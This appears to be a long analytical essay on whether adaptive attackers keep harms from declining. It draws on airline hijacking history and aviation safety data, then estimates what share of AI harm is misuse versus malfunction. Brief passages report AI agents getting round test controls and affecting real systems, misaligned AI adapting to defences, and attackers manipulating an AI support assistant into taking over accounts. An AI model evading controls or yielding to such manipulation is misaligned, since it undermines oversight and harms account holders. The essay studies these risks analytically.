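The first recorded hijacking of an American airliner was on 1 May 1961, when a hijacker forced a flight from Miami to go to Cuba. Seven more followed by the end of 1967, and 124 in the next five years. William Landes, an economist at the University of Chicago, studied them in *An Economic Study of U.S. Aircraft Hijacking, 1961-1976*. Until 1972 most hijackers wanted a free trip to Cuba, and 96% of the 1969 hijackers tried to get there. They had good reason to expect to get away with it, because the authorities caught only 15% of the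 1968 offenders within a year.

Governments then took several steps to make hijacking harder and riskier. Cuba made hijacking a crime in October 1970, and armed marshals began riding on some American flights. In January 1972 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, ordered airlines to screen passengers by one or more suggested methods, such as checking their identity or comparing them with a profile of past hijackers. From 5 January 1973 airlines had to search every passenger and carry-on bag electronically. In February the United States and Cuba agreed to return hijackers or put them on trial, and the FAA required police at every checkpoint.

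There was one American hijacking in 1973 and there were ten over the next three years. The authorities caught every one of the hijackers.

Landes's counts imply that the yearly number of hijackings fell by about 88% in the United States and 57% elsewhere. The end of a worldwide fad could therefore explain part of the American drop, but if it explained all of it, hijackings should have fallen as quickly in other countries. Some of the foreign drop may also have come from metal detectors, which other countries were starting to install. Landes also found that American arrest rates and sentences had no significant effect on foreign hijackings, so those variables were not simply tracking the fad. He estimated that without the searches and the better chance of capture, there would have been at least 41 more American hijackings by autumn 1976.

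Dugan, LaFree and Piquero (2005), in *Testing a Rational Choice Model of Airline Hijackings*, used a larger set of 826 attempts around the world between 1947 and 1985. They measured the number of days from each attempt to the next and estimated how much each policy changed the chance of a new one:

h(Y) = λ₀(Y) · e^(βP + other factors)

Here h is the chance that the next attempt comes Y days after the last one, given that it has not come sooner, and λ₀ is what that chance would be without the policy. P is 0 before the policy and 1 afterwards. If β is −1, the policy cuts the chance to e^(−1), or 37%, of what it would have been. The other factors include the year, the hijacker's purpose and the success of recent attempts. These are the results for the measures of early 1973.

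| Kind of hijacking | Attempts | β | Change in the chance of a new attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 826 | −0.949 | −61% |
| Flights from US airports | 265 | −1.598 | −80% |
| Flights from elsewhere | 556 | −0.653 | −48% |
| By terrorists | 123 | −0.644 | −47%, but possibly chance |
| By others | 700 | −0.996 | −63% |

Dugan and colleagues had to treat the metal detectors, the police and the treaty with Cuba as one measure because all three came within a month. They found no such benefit for American flights from the looser screening order of 1972. They suggest that hijackers noticed metal detectors and police more than the earlier checks. The 1972 order also let airlines choose among screening methods, so a hijacker could look for an airline with weak checks, whereas the 1973 search applied to everyone.

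They concluded that the policies deterred ordinary hijackers but not terrorists. Their evidence that terrorists were not deterred is weak. With only 123 terrorist cases, the true effect on them could be anywhere from a 76% reduction to a 17% increase, and chance could easily explain the difference between the two groups.

### Copying success

The 1973 measures also made attempts less likely to succeed. For flights from US airports, the estimated chance of success fell from 30% to 5%. This affected later attempts too, because hijackers copied one another. Dugan and colleagues found that a run of successful hijackings made a new attempt more likely, while a run of attempts regardless of outcome did not.

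Holden's 1986 study of American hijackings between 1968 and 1972 estimated that each successful hijacking for transport led to 0.75 further attempts, half of them within 60 days. If all the further attempts had succeeded, one hijacking would have led to three more attempts in total (0.75 + 0.75² + 0.75³ and so on). If only half had succeeded, it would have led to 1.2.

Holden found that a successful hijacking for money led to two more attempts. At that rate, a wave grows while more than half of the attempts succeed and dies out once fewer do. A defence that lowers the success rate slightly can therefore end a wave if it brings the rate below half. Learning from one another helped the hijackers while most attempts succeeded, but it also spread news of failures once they began to fail.

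The ransom hijackings show how quickly this can happen. In November 1971 a man known as D. B. Cooper extorted $200,000 from an airline and escaped by parachute. Nobody has ever found him. Within about a year, seventeen imitators tried the same thing, demanding over $300,000 on average. Three died and the authorities captured the other fourteen. The eleven who went to prison received an average of 43 years. Engineers also modified the rear doors that the hijackers had jumped from so that the doors would no longer open in flight.

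Cooper's $200,000 averages about $11,000 per attempt over all eighteen attempts, which carried a very high chance of prison or death. People had stopped trying by the end of 1972, before the metal detectors arrived.

### Where the terrorists went

Step 2 of the argument is that attackers turn to another opportunity when a defender removes one, and there is good evidence that some hijackers did. Enders and Sandler (1993), in *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies*, analysed quarterly data on international terrorist attacks from 1968 to 1988. After airports installed metal detectors, hijackings fell, but kidnappings, assassinations and seizures of buildings with hostages inside all increased. Similarly, after governments fortified their embassies, attackers seized fewer buildings and carried out more assassinations.

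The University of Alabama's *For Terrorists, It's All About Resources* describes a one-for-one exchange of hijackings for other attacks. A review of five studies found a similar pattern, according to CrimeSolutions, a US Department of Justice database of crime prevention research. Tighter airport security was associated with about six fewer hijackings per unit of time and about seven more terrorist attacks of other kinds. The combined change was not statistically significant.

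Four of the five studies used data from between 1968 and 1988 and probably share many of the same attacks, so the five are not separate pieces of evidence. Better evidence is scarce. *The Effectiveness of Counter‐Terrorism Strategies*, a review by Lum, Kennedy and Sherley (2006), found only seven moderately rigorous evaluations among more than 20,000 studies of terrorism.

Replacing hijackings with an equal number of assassinations can also increase deaths. The 305 hijackings from 1968 to 1972 killed 46 people, and most killed nobody, whereas assassins set out to kill. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) reports that Sandler concluded that attackers who switched from buildings to people may have carried out fewer attacks but caused greater human harm.

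Yet this displacement was among terrorists, who made only 123 of the 826 hijacking attempts (about 15%) in Dugan and colleagues' data. Hijackers who wanted to reach Cuba could not get there by kidnapping a diplomat, and those who wanted money had easier ways to get it. When governments closed off hijacking, most hijackers had no similar alternative and gave up.

How much the displacement matters also depends on whose safety one measures. Airline passengers became safer whether terrorists gave up or began kidnapping people on the ground, and hijackings per flight would fall in either case. Similarly, if an AI developer's safeguards drove fraudsters to a rival's model, the developer's own record would improve even if the total amount of fraud stayed the same.

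### Eleven hijackings in 2001

There were 11 hijackings in 2001, a low number by the standards of the previous thirty years. The four on 11 September killed 2,996 people, about 65 times as many as the whole wave of 1968 to 1972. The wave's average of 0.15 deaths per hijacking was accurate for hijackers who wanted to land, but a forecaster who applied it to these four would have expected less than one death.

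The attackers had found a use for hijacking that existing practices did nothing to prevent. The United States had long had a policy of not resisting hijackers bound for Cuba, because resistance seemed more likely to get people killed. The FAA also defined a successful hijacking as if hijackers wanted to survive. It counts a hijacking as successful if the hijackers reach their destination and the authorities do not immediately arrest or kill them. Dugan and colleagues point out that, by this definition, the 11 September hijackers failed.

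Governments responded with reinforced cockpit doors and much stricter screening, and hijackings fell to a handful a year. Jeffrey Price, an aviation security professor, told the travel trade magazine Recommend that the main reason was a change in the threat. Passengers and crew used to assume that a hijacked plane would land, but now they would fight back. The hijackers' method depended on surprise, so it was unlikely to work again. The new defence cost nothing and began within hours, when passengers on the fourth plane heard what had happened to the others and attacked their hijackers.

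Attackers kept looking for other methods. David Pekoske, then head of the US Transportation Security Administration, listed explosives hidden in shoes, underwear and soft drinks as threats of the 2000s, and explosives inside electronics and attacks on the public areas of airports as threats of the 2010s. The deadliest bombing of an airliner since 2001 destroyed a Russian Metrojet plane over Sinai in 2015 and killed all 224 people on board.

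So aviation supports step 2 of the argument and contradicts step 3 as a general rule. Attackers adapted throughout, but the methods still available to them were harder or reached fewer people, and hijacking never returned to its earlier level. Driscoll argues that systems built to withstand extremely rare faults should also withstand attackers. This correctly predicts the decline but not the reason for it, since hijackers were stopped by searches, police, prison sentences and angry passengers rather than by backup computers and spare engines.

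### What kills airline passengers now

As crashes became rarer, mistaken shootdowns became the leading cause of death on commercial airliners, according to *Missiles Are Now Biggest Killer Of Fliers* (Michaels and Katz, 2024) in the Wall Street Journal. They killed more than 500 people between 2014 and 2024, after ten years without a fatal shootdown of a scheduled passenger flight. The total includes 298 people on a Malaysia Airlines flight over Ukraine in 2014, 176 on a Ukrainian airliner that Iranian forces hit in 2020, and 38 on an Azerbaijan Airlines flight that a Russian missile apparently struck in December 2024.

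*800 Lives Lost* (Petersen 2025), a review of major crashes since 2014, ranks the causes differently, with mechanical failure and pilot error first at 1,303 deaths and suicide by pilots second at 800. Shootdowns can be the leading cause only if one splits accidents into many types. The figure of 800 is uncertain because only one of the four crashes it counts is an established pilot suicide. In that crash, in 2015, a Germanwings co-pilot deliberately flew into the French Alps, killing 150. Investigators had not settled the cause of the other three.

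Petersen's list leaves out the Ukrainian airliner and the Metrojet bombing. The version below adds them and moves the 2025 collision between an airliner and an army helicopter near Washington to the accidents.

| Cause, 2014 to July 2025 | Deaths |
|---|---|
| Accidents on Petersen's list, including the Washington collision | 1,370 |
| Shootdowns | 512 |
| Bombing | 224 |
| Deliberate act by a pilot, established | 150 |
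| Deliberate act by a pilot, suspected | about 630 |

The list of accidents is incomplete, so the table doesn't give exact shares. But of the people behind these deaths, only the bombers were adaptive adversaries.

When a missile crew mistakes an airliner for an enemy aircraft, the deaths are accidents, since nobody meant to kill the passengers. Airlines can prevent them by avoiding war zones, and the crew will not try to get around that precaution. Shootdowns still don't decline the way engine failures do, because wars break out in new places and each time a government has to decide to close its airspace.

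A pilot who crashes on purpose does intend harm, and he knows the aircraft's defences better than any outsider. The Germanwings co-pilot locked the captain out with the reinforced door that airlines had fitted to stop hijackers. But he died in the attack and belonged to no group that could try again, so blocking his method would not have led a successor to look for another.

Insiders remain a danger. In 2026 somebody attacked the captain of a FlyDubai plane in the cockpit, and Israel prepared to shoot the aircraft down, according to CBS News (*Israel was prepared to shoot down FlyDubai plane after attack on captain, sources say*, 2026).

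Shootdowns make up a growing share of deaths partly because accidents have declined, which would raise that share even if the number of shootdown deaths stayed the same. The 512 shootdown deaths from 2014 to 2024 average about 47 a year. That equals 7% of the 680 passenger deaths a year that Cirium counted in the 2000s, and a third of the 137 a year in the five years to 2024. The usual safety figures don't show this change because IATA, as Skift notes, leaves what it calls security-related events out of its accident totals, as does Airbus.

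In 2026, deliberate attacks on aviation reached a new scale. Katz reported in *Air Travel Emerges as Dangerous Front Line in Global Conflicts* (2026) that missiles and drones had repeatedly hit major Middle Eastern airports since the war with Iran began in February. On 10 October, a Houthi missile killed at least 12 people at Riyadh's main airport and injured more than 300. Airport searches cannot stop missiles and drones launched from hundreds of miles away. ICAO had said in September that it was revising its guidance on flying near conflicts, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *ICAO revises conflict zone aviation safety guidance following Ukraine’s warning* (2026).

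### False positions

Interference with satellite navigation is also growing. Jamming drowns out the signals that tell an aircraft where it is, and spoofing replaces them with false ones. Between 2023 and 2025, reports to IATA of jamming rose by 67% and of spoofing by 193%. Flights increased by only about a tenth, so interference per flight rose too, unless crews became much more likely to report it.

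Jamming resembles the static on Lin and colleagues' noisy line, because the crew can usually tell that the signal is gone. Spoofing, which grew faster, is more deceptive and closer to Satan's computer, because the instruments may keep showing a plausible position that is wrong.

IATA says that backup systems keep these flights safe. Driscoll's argument holds here, because equipment that lets a crew carry on after a receiver fails also helps when somebody interferes with the receiver. But one false signal can mislead every aircraft in range at once. The senders are often soldiers trying to confuse enemy drones, and airlines cannot punish those soldiers. Airlines have prevented much of the harm without reducing the number of attacks.

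### Accidents with no opponent and no decline

The argument would also be weaker if accidents failed to become rarer where nobody was attacking. We have already seen examples of this in shipping and hospitals, and there are others in aviation.

The Flight Safety Foundation's *2025 Safety Report* (2026) counts 26 accidents to corporate jets in 2017 and 34 in 2025, with an average of 35 a year from 2020 to 2024. The Foundation describes demand for business flying as strong, so the accident rate per flight may have fallen somewhat, but it is unlikely to have fallen as fast as the airlines' death risk. For the rate to have fallen by the same 7.4% a year, corporate flying would have had to grow to almost two and a half times its 2017 level by 2025.

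Fatal corporate jet accidents rose to 13 in 2025, from an average of 7.4 over the previous five years. Chance alone would produce a year that bad about once in 25 years, so it is too early to call this a trend. The industry already knew the causes but had not eliminated them. Twelve of the 34 aircraft that had accidents ran off the runway, which is consistently the most common type of accident for these jets.

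Airlines differ in a similar way. In 2025, IATA members had 0.72 accidents per million flights and other airlines had 3.09, more than four times as many. Some of that gap must reflect older aircraft and more difficult airports. But both groups have access to the same lessons, and IATA requires its members to pass a safety audit. The gap therefore also suggests that safety depends a good deal on whether someone makes airlines apply those lessons.

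The Flight Safety Foundation recorded 83 cases of lithium batteries catching fire or overheating on passenger aircraft in 2024 and 101 in 2025, and the number has risen every year since 2020. Investigators think a power bank in an overhead locker probably started the fire that destroyed an Air Busan jet in January 2025. Better reporting may explain some of the rise. Growth in air traffic explains little of it, because flights increased by only about 2% in 2025 while battery events increased by 22%. Airlines have to deal with products that other industries design and passengers carry aboard. As with new code in a program, new products introduce faults as fast as people learn to handle the old ones.

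Other causes are hard to remove. In 2025, turbulence was the most common type of airliner accident for the fourth year running, with 26 cases compared with an average of about 23 over the previous five years. Pilots can avoid some turbulence, but the main protection is still a fastened seat belt, which depends on each passenger.

A known danger can persist when nobody acts on the warnings. The Foundation blames the collision near Washington, which killed 67 people, partly on a failure to respond to warning signs with timely precautions.

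### Which features of an attacker matter

These cases suggest rival explanations for the records of aviation and software. One is that safety improves when those who can prevent harm also have to pay for failing to. By Landes's figures, the 1973 searches added about 26 cents in cost per passenger. For that to be worthwhile, the average passenger would have had to value avoiding a hijacking at between $77,000 and $219,000. Airlines might have hesitated to pay for the searches on their own, but the government required all of them to do so, and everyone who flew shared the cost. This explanation also fits the stalled accident records, where known remedies exist and nobody insists on them. It does less to explain why hijackers' attempts to reach Cuba fell by about a third after October 1970, when a new Cuban law changed their prospects and cost the airlines nothing.

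Another explanation is how fast a product changes. Airlines replaced their whole fleets after 1973, but a checkpoint works for any aircraft, so designers did not have to rebuild the defence for each new model. Software companies often have to rebuild their defences when their products change. Rapid change can explain the battery fires and much of the stock model's result about new code. But corporate jets change slowly and their accidents have not clearly declined, so a stable product is not enough to reduce accidents.

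The clearest difference among the attacks is whether attackers can strike from a distance without punishment. Hijackers had to board the aircraft. While Cuba offered them refuge, the authorities caught few of them and attempts multiplied. When the refuge closed, attempts fell. Chip cards moved some British card fraud from shops to online orders and foreign cash machines. Soldiers who jam satellite signals and militias who fire missiles at airports never have to come within reach of the authorities.

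The table sets these cases beside a second difference, which is whether the attackers could get what they wanted in some other way.

| Attack | Did the attacker have to be there? | Was there another way to the same end? | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hijacking for transport or ransom | Yes | Hardly any | Almost disappeared |
| Hijacking by terrorists | Yes | Kidnapping and assassination | Partly moved elsewhere |
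| Use of cloned cards in British shops | Yes | Online orders and foreign cash machines | Partly moved elsewhere |
| Missile attacks on airports | No | Not needed, as the first way stayed open | Grew in 2026 |
| Satellite-navigation interference | No | Not needed, as the first way stayed open | Grew from 2023 to 2025 |

Five cases cannot settle the matter, especially as they differ in other ways. War alone might explain the last two rows. Suicide attackers are also an exception, because they have to be present but do not fear prison. A lower chance of success stopped them from repeating 11 September.

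Still, attackers' ability to adapt is a poor guide by itself to whether a technology gets safer. Hijackers adapted for three decades, moving from trips to Cuba to ransoms, parachutes and suicide attacks, yet hijackings declined. Hijackers had to pass through a gate where defenders could search everyone, most of them feared capture, and few had a good substitute for an aeroplane. An online fraudster, by contrast, may live in a country that won't prosecute him, can write to a million people in a day, and wants money, which he can take in many ways.

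Misuse of AI falls between these two. A company that runs its model on its own computers can screen every request, much as an airport screens every passenger, and it can refuse a user or close an account. A criminal who downloads a model and runs it himself avoids that screening.

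## How much AI harm is misuse and how much is malfunction

If harm from misuse and harm from malfunction follow different trends, forecasting total AI harm requires an estimate of each. Forecasters can estimate the share caused by attackers from incidents, money lost, deaths and injuries, or expected future harm, and the answers differ widely. Attackers account for roughly half of recently reported incidents but few of the known deaths outside war.

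### Counting incidents

Most counts of AI harm come from two collections of press reports. The editors of the AI Incident Database gather news of any "alleged harm or near harm event" involving an AI system, according to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026). The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that uses language models to find incidents in the news. The monitor's definition of an incident covers harm from the development, use or malfunction of AI, so it includes both misuse and errors. The monitor also records hazards, events that could plausibly lead to harm.

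The OECD monitor records far more entries each month than the AI Incident Database. Atherton's *AI Incident Roundup* (2026) reports that editors added 109 entries to the database between February and April 2026, or about 36 a month. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) reports that the OECD monitor recorded more than 4,600 incidents and hazards between January and August, or at least 575 a month.

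Neither definition depends on whether anyone meant the harm, so researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) had a language model label the entries in the AI Incident Database by intent. Their scheme classes an incident as intentional if the harm was an expected result of pursuing a goal, and unintentional if it was unexpected. The database shows these labels for 988 incidents, of which 416 (42%) are intentional, 560 unintentional and 12 unclear.

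The intentional group includes more than misuse and attacks. One of MIT's examples is an AI system that somebody programmed to show bias, which a company could do for profit without attacking anyone. A separate label, for harm by "malicious actors", covers only 283 of the 988 incidents (29%), so at least 133 intentional incidents fall outside it. Some of these are still adversarial, because MIT files attacks on AI systems under privacy and security. The adversarial share of this collection is probably between 29% and 42%.

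The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Risk Classification Overview*, which uses a later version of the labels, gives higher figures. It classes 51% of incidents as intentional and 35% as involving malicious actors (57% for 2025 alone). About three-quarters of the malicious incidents were fraud, scams or targeted manipulation. The percentages imply a total of about 1,200 incidents. If the labels on the first 988 had stayed the same, about nine in ten of the newer incidents would need to be intentional. That seems too many, so changes in the automated labelling probably explain part of the rise.

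*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) merged both collections with a third and removed duplicates, which left 9,001 incidents up to September 2026. Of these, 43% fall under malicious actors and 13% under AI system safety. The remaining 44% includes discrimination, leaks of private data and false statements by chatbots. Much of that is malfunction too, so it would be wrong to compare only the first two groups and conclude that 77% of AI harm is adversarial.

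*RiskNet* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) has the largest collection, with 54,386 incidents drawn from hundreds of millions of news records. One incident can have several labels.

| Collection | Incidents | Share involving attackers |
|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database, earlier labels | 988 | 29% malicious actors, 42% intentional |
| MIT AI Risk Initiative, later labels | about 1,200 | 35% malicious actors (57% in 2025), 51% intentional |
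| Allmendinger and colleagues | 9,001 | 43% malicious actors |
| Zhang and colleagues | 54,386 | 18% cyberattacks and weapons, 12% fraud and manipulation, 9% attacks on AI systems |

The totals look similar, but the kinds of incidents behind them differ greatly. Cyberattacks and weapons make up 18% of the incidents in RiskNet but less than 1% of those in the AI Incident Database (at most six of 988). About two-thirds of the reports behind RiskNet's incidents come from a commercial collection of negative Chinese-language news about AI. The choice of news sources can therefore affect the results more than the definition of an attack.

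### How reliable the labels are

Reviewers can usually tell a scam from a software error. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot study in which two experts and eight language models labelled the same ten incidents. On questions of cause, including intent, all the models agreed with the experts' joint verdict more often than the two experts agreed with each other. But with only ten incidents, one different label could move some scores by ten percentage points.

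Cases between carelessness and malice are harder to classify. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, reports that its coders agreed least on a few boundaries, including the one between improper and malicious use. A teenager who makes a humiliating fake picture of a classmate as a joke could fall on either side.

Labelling errors also push an estimate towards one half. The model that labelled RiskNet judged intent correctly in 78% of test cases. Suppose it errs equally often in both directions, and that the true adversarial share is 20%. It would label 78% of the adversarial incidents correctly and 22% of the others wrongly, and so report

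0.78 · 20% + 0.22 · 80% ≈ 33%

A true share of 40% would come out as 44%.

Weighting incidents by severity would bring the count closer to a measure of harm, but people disagree much more about severity than about intent. The two experts' agreement on severity scored only 0.31, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Still, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *High Severity Multiple Categories* reports that malicious actors account for a growing share of the incidents that cause moderate or severe harm of several kinds, which suggests that attacks are not all trivial.

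### What the press leaves out

These collections all depend mainly on what journalists choose to report. Daniel Atherton, an editor at the AI Incident Database, told Booth (*What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms*, 2026) that reporters cover only some incidents, only some of those reach the database, and part of the recent rise reflects greater media interest in AI.

News coverage distorts the measured share of attacks only if journalists report attacks and errors at different rates. They probably report attacks more often, since a scam has a victim, a culprit and often a police report, while a person who follows a chatbot's bad advice may never find out that it was wrong. If attacks caused 20% of incidents but journalists were four times as likely to report an attack as an error, attacks would make up half of the reports.

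The collections also count an ongoing episode as one incident. In late December 2025, an update to Grok, xAI's chatbot, let users turn photographs of real women and children into sexualised images. Booth cites an estimate that Grok was producing 6,700 such images an hour. The collections count this the same as a chatbot insulting one student.

The shares also depend on which companies are counted. Allmendinger and colleagues matched 1,901 of their incidents to companies that file reports with the US stock market regulator and had built or used the AI system involved. Malicious actors accounted for 8% of these incidents, compared with 43% of all incidents, while AI system safety accounted for 30%, compared with 13%. Much of the difference arises because scammers rarely reveal which AI tools they used. In 1,706 of the 3,828 malicious incidents, nobody had named the company behind the AI.

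### Money

The FBI's report on internet crime in 2025 was the first to count crimes involving AI separately. Victims filed 22,364 complaints that referred to AI and lost $893 million, according to PPC Land. That was about 4% of all losses reported to the FBI that year. The average loss was about $40,000, roughly twice the average for all complaints. Investment scams accounted for $632 million of the AI-related losses, as iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* reports.

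The FBI says the true figure may be higher. A victim who hears a cloned voice may never learn that it was artificial. But criminals ran investment scams before they had AI, and some of these victims would have lost their money anyway. The $893 million measures fraud involving AI, which may be more than the fraud that AI caused.

There is no comparable total for losses from AI errors. The FBI's centre takes complaints about crime, so its total leaves out losses from a chatbot's wrong answer. Some individual losses are known. In 2021 the American property company Zillow wrote down about $304 million on houses it had bought with the help of price-forecasting software, and closed its home-buying business. Most errors cost much less. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay a passenger about C$800 because the airline's chatbot had given him wrong information about refunds.

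If AI errors cost 22 million Americans $40 each in a year, the total would about match all the AI fraud reported to the FBI, and hardly anyone would complain about losing $40. The adversarial share of money lost therefore depends on the total cost of AI errors, which nobody has measured. If errors cost Americans between $300 million and $3 billion a year, and AI fraud costs between the reported $893 million and $3.5 billion (a fifth of all the fraud reported to the FBI), the adversarial share could be anything from 23% to 92%.

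Some large losses are hard to classify as either misuse or malfunction. Meta agreed to pay $650 million to settle an Illinois privacy case over face recognition on Facebook. The software worked as Meta intended, and no criminal was involved.

### Deaths and injuries

Cars account for many of the best-documented deaths. American road safety officials investigated Tesla's Autopilot, which steers and brakes while the driver is supposed to watch the road. In April 2024 they reported 211 crashes in which a Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or hit less hard. These crashes killed 14 people and injured 49. An Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018.

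By the end of 2025, American families had sued Character.AI or OpenAI over at least seven suicides, several of them by teenagers. The lawsuits allege that the companies' chatbots encouraged the users or failed to direct them to help. No court had yet decided whether a chatbot caused any of the deaths, and OpenAI denied responsibility.

Deaths from medical errors are the hardest to find. In 2025 doctors described a man who consulted ChatGPT, replaced table salt with a toxic bromide compound and spent three weeks in hospital. Errors in hospital software can affect many more patients without leaving as clear a trace. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested software that warns doctors of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software missed 1,709 of the 2,552 patients who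 had sepsis. Doctors may have recognised many of these cases themselves, and if a patient died, the death certificate would list sepsis as the cause, not software.

Few deaths are known to have involved misuse of AI. Investigators said that the bombers in two 2025 attacks in the United States, in Las Vegas and Palm Springs, had asked a chatbot for information beforehand. Only the bombers died, and 11 other people were injured. In August 2025 a Connecticut man killed his mother and himself. Her estate sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had reinforced his delusions, which would be a malfunction even though he killed her deliberately.

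Leaving out the hospital software, these cases include 23 deaths that no attacker caused. If the mother's killing counts as adversarial, attackers account for 1 in 24 deaths, or 4%. Counting the two bombers' own deaths raises that to 3 in 26, or 12%. Across the bombings and the Tesla crashes, 11 of 60 injuries were adversarial, or 18%. These figures are rough because the list is incomplete and the numbers are small. One attack that killed 25 people with a chatbot's help would push the adversarial share of deaths above half.

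Armies use AI to select targets and guide drones, and they mean to kill. If the deaths they cause this way counted, nearly all deaths involving AI would be deliberate. The World Internet Conference's analysis and most forecasts of civilian AI harm leave out military uses.

These are also gross figures. A driving system that causes some deaths may prevent others, and a person who planned a bombing with a chatbot might have found the same instructions elsewhere.

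### Harm that has not happened yet

Past deaths and losses provide little evidence about disasters that have never occurred. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* separates malicious use from malfunctions but doesn't estimate their relative size. On malicious use, it says that criminals and state-backed attackers already use AI, and that several developers added safeguards in 2025 because they couldn't rule out that their models would help novices make biological or chemical weapons. On malfunctions, it says that known methods reduce errors, but not enough for many high-stakes uses. It judged that AI systems could not yet escape human control, though they were improving in relevant abilities. That judgement predates July 2026, when OpenAI's agents got round the controls on a test and affected real systems.

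Surveys rarely ask the same people to estimate the probabilities of misuse and loss of control in the same terms. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers. Asked how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, respondents gave a median answer of 5%. The median was 10% on another question, which asked about the same outcome caused by "human inability to control future advanced AI systems".

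These answers are inconsistent, because loss of control is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction and can't be more likely than all of them combined. Subtracting the median for loss of control from the median for all causes would give misuse a probability of minus 5%. Different groups of researchers answered the two questions, and naming a specific cause may have made the outcome easier to imagine. A forecaster therefore can't get an adversarial share from such a survey.

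In *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, Clarke, Carlier and Schuett (2021) asked researchers about misuse and several other routes to catastrophe, including loss of control. The researchers disagreed considerably about which was most likely, and most said they were very unsure of their own answers.

In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts how AI would affect the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median expert put the chance at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI could match a team of top virologists on a test of laboratory problem-solving. Even with AI that capable, the estimate fell to 0.4% if strong safeguards were in place.

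An extra 1.2 percentage points a year, multiplied by 100,000 deaths, is an average of at least 1,200 deaths a year. That is far more than all the deaths from chatbots and Autopilot listed above, although no such epidemic has happened. The share of these deaths that attackers would cause is also uncertain, because a human-caused epidemic could start with a laboratory accident.

### Why one rare event can outweigh a thousand common ones

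The same arithmetic applies to any very large harm. Suppose every year there are 1,000 small incidents, each doing 1 unit of harm, and a 1% chance of one event that does 1,000,000 units.

1. The small incidents do 1,000 · 1 = 1,000 units of harm a year.
2. The large event does 0.01 · 1,000,000 = 10,000 units a year on average.
3. The expected total is 11,000 units, of which the large event accounts for 91%.

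In 99 years out of 100, the large event doesn't happen, and the records contain only the small incidents. If those are all malfunctions and the large event would be an attack, the recorded adversarial share in those years is 0%, while the expected share is 91%. If the small incidents are scams and the large event would be a loss of control, the recorded share is 100% and the expected share is 9%.

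The result is very sensitive to the chance of the large event, as the table shows.

| Yearly chance of the large event | Expected harm from it each year | Its share of all expected harm | Chance of not seeing it in 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 91% | 82% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 50% | 98% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 9% | 99.8% |

Twenty years without such an event would hardly help a forecaster choose between the rows. The forecaster has to rely on models and expert judgement, and honest experts' estimates for something that has never happened can easily differ by a factor of a hundred.

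If an attack and a malfunction could each cause an equally large disaster, common incidents hardly matter, and the adversarial share of harm depends on which disaster is more likely. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord put the risk of an existential catastrophe over the next century at 1 in 10 from AI that doesn't share human goals and 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics. If every such pandemic were an attack carried out with AI, misuse would account for a quarter of the combined risk. These are one person's estimates, and he left out other misuses of AI, such as helping a dictator stay in power.

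Ord's larger figure is for misaligned AI, which counts here as malfunction. If such a system adapted to people's defences, a forecaster asking whether harm will decline should group it with the attackers. Adaptive opponents would then account for all of the risk instead of a quarter.

### Harms with no attacker and no fault

Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe argued in *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019) that dividing harms into accidents and misuse is too narrow. Analysts who do this look at the last step in a chain of causes, such as an engineer's mistake or a criminal's use of the tool. Zwetsloot and Dafoe wanted them to look also at structure, meaning how a technology changes the situation in which people act and how that situation shapes the technology.

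They used the Uber crash as an example. The car's sensors had detected the pedestrian in time to brake, but engineers had switched off the emergency braking because they worried that an oversensitive system would make the car look bad beside its competitors. Nuclear deterrence is another example. If AI helped one country find another's hidden missiles, the second country might feel pressure to fire first in a crisis. That could start a war even though no AI system had failed and nobody had used one for a crime.

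David Krueger, a machine-learning researcher, objected to the word "accident" in *Why I Hate the "Accident vs. Misuse" AI X-Risk Dichotomy* (2023) because it suggests that careful people had bad luck. He thought a catastrophe was more likely to come from people who knew the risks and took them anyway, often because they were competing with others.

One reply is that structural causes such as competition usually do harm through accidents and attacks. Competition made the Uber crash more likely, but the person who died was the victim of an accident. A forecaster predicting whether such crashes will become rarer can keep the two categories and treat competition as a reason why learning may be slow. Krueger's point fits this approach, because recklessness affects who is to blame, while the adversarial share depends on whether someone wanted the harm. When a regulator bans a dangerous practice,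 a reckless company may look for another way to save money, but it does not look for another way to hurt people.

This reply does not work for harms that build up without a particular event. According to the World Internet Conference, the Bank of Korea found that employment among people aged 15 to 29 fell by 285,000 between June 2022 and June 2026, and that 268,000 of those jobs were in industries highly exposed to AI. The bank could not say how much of the decline was caused by AI. If AI did cause some of it, employers were using working tools for ordinary purposes, so that part of the loss is neither misuse nor malfunction.

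Incident lists nearly always miss this type of harm. Zhang and colleagues kept only reports with an identifiable actor, an AI system, and a time or place. Allmendinger and colleagues matched 1,901 incidents to listed companies, and 105 of them, about 6%, involved damage to the information ecosystem or the concentration of power.

Structural harm needs its own category, and forecasters have to say whether they include it when they estimate the adversarial share. If misuse did 40 units of harm, malfunction 40 and structural change 20, the adversarial share would be 40% of all harm but 50% of the harm from misuse and malfunction alone.

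### When a malfunction lets an attacker in

Some harm needs both a failure and a person who exploits it. In April 2026 hackers took over other people's Instagram accounts by persuading the platform's AI support assistant to link them to new email addresses. The accounts included those of the shop chain Sephora and the former Obama White House. Allmendinger and colleagues coded this as a security weakness in an AI system, a type of case they group with system failures. It would count as an attack if cases were sorted by whether someone intended the harm.

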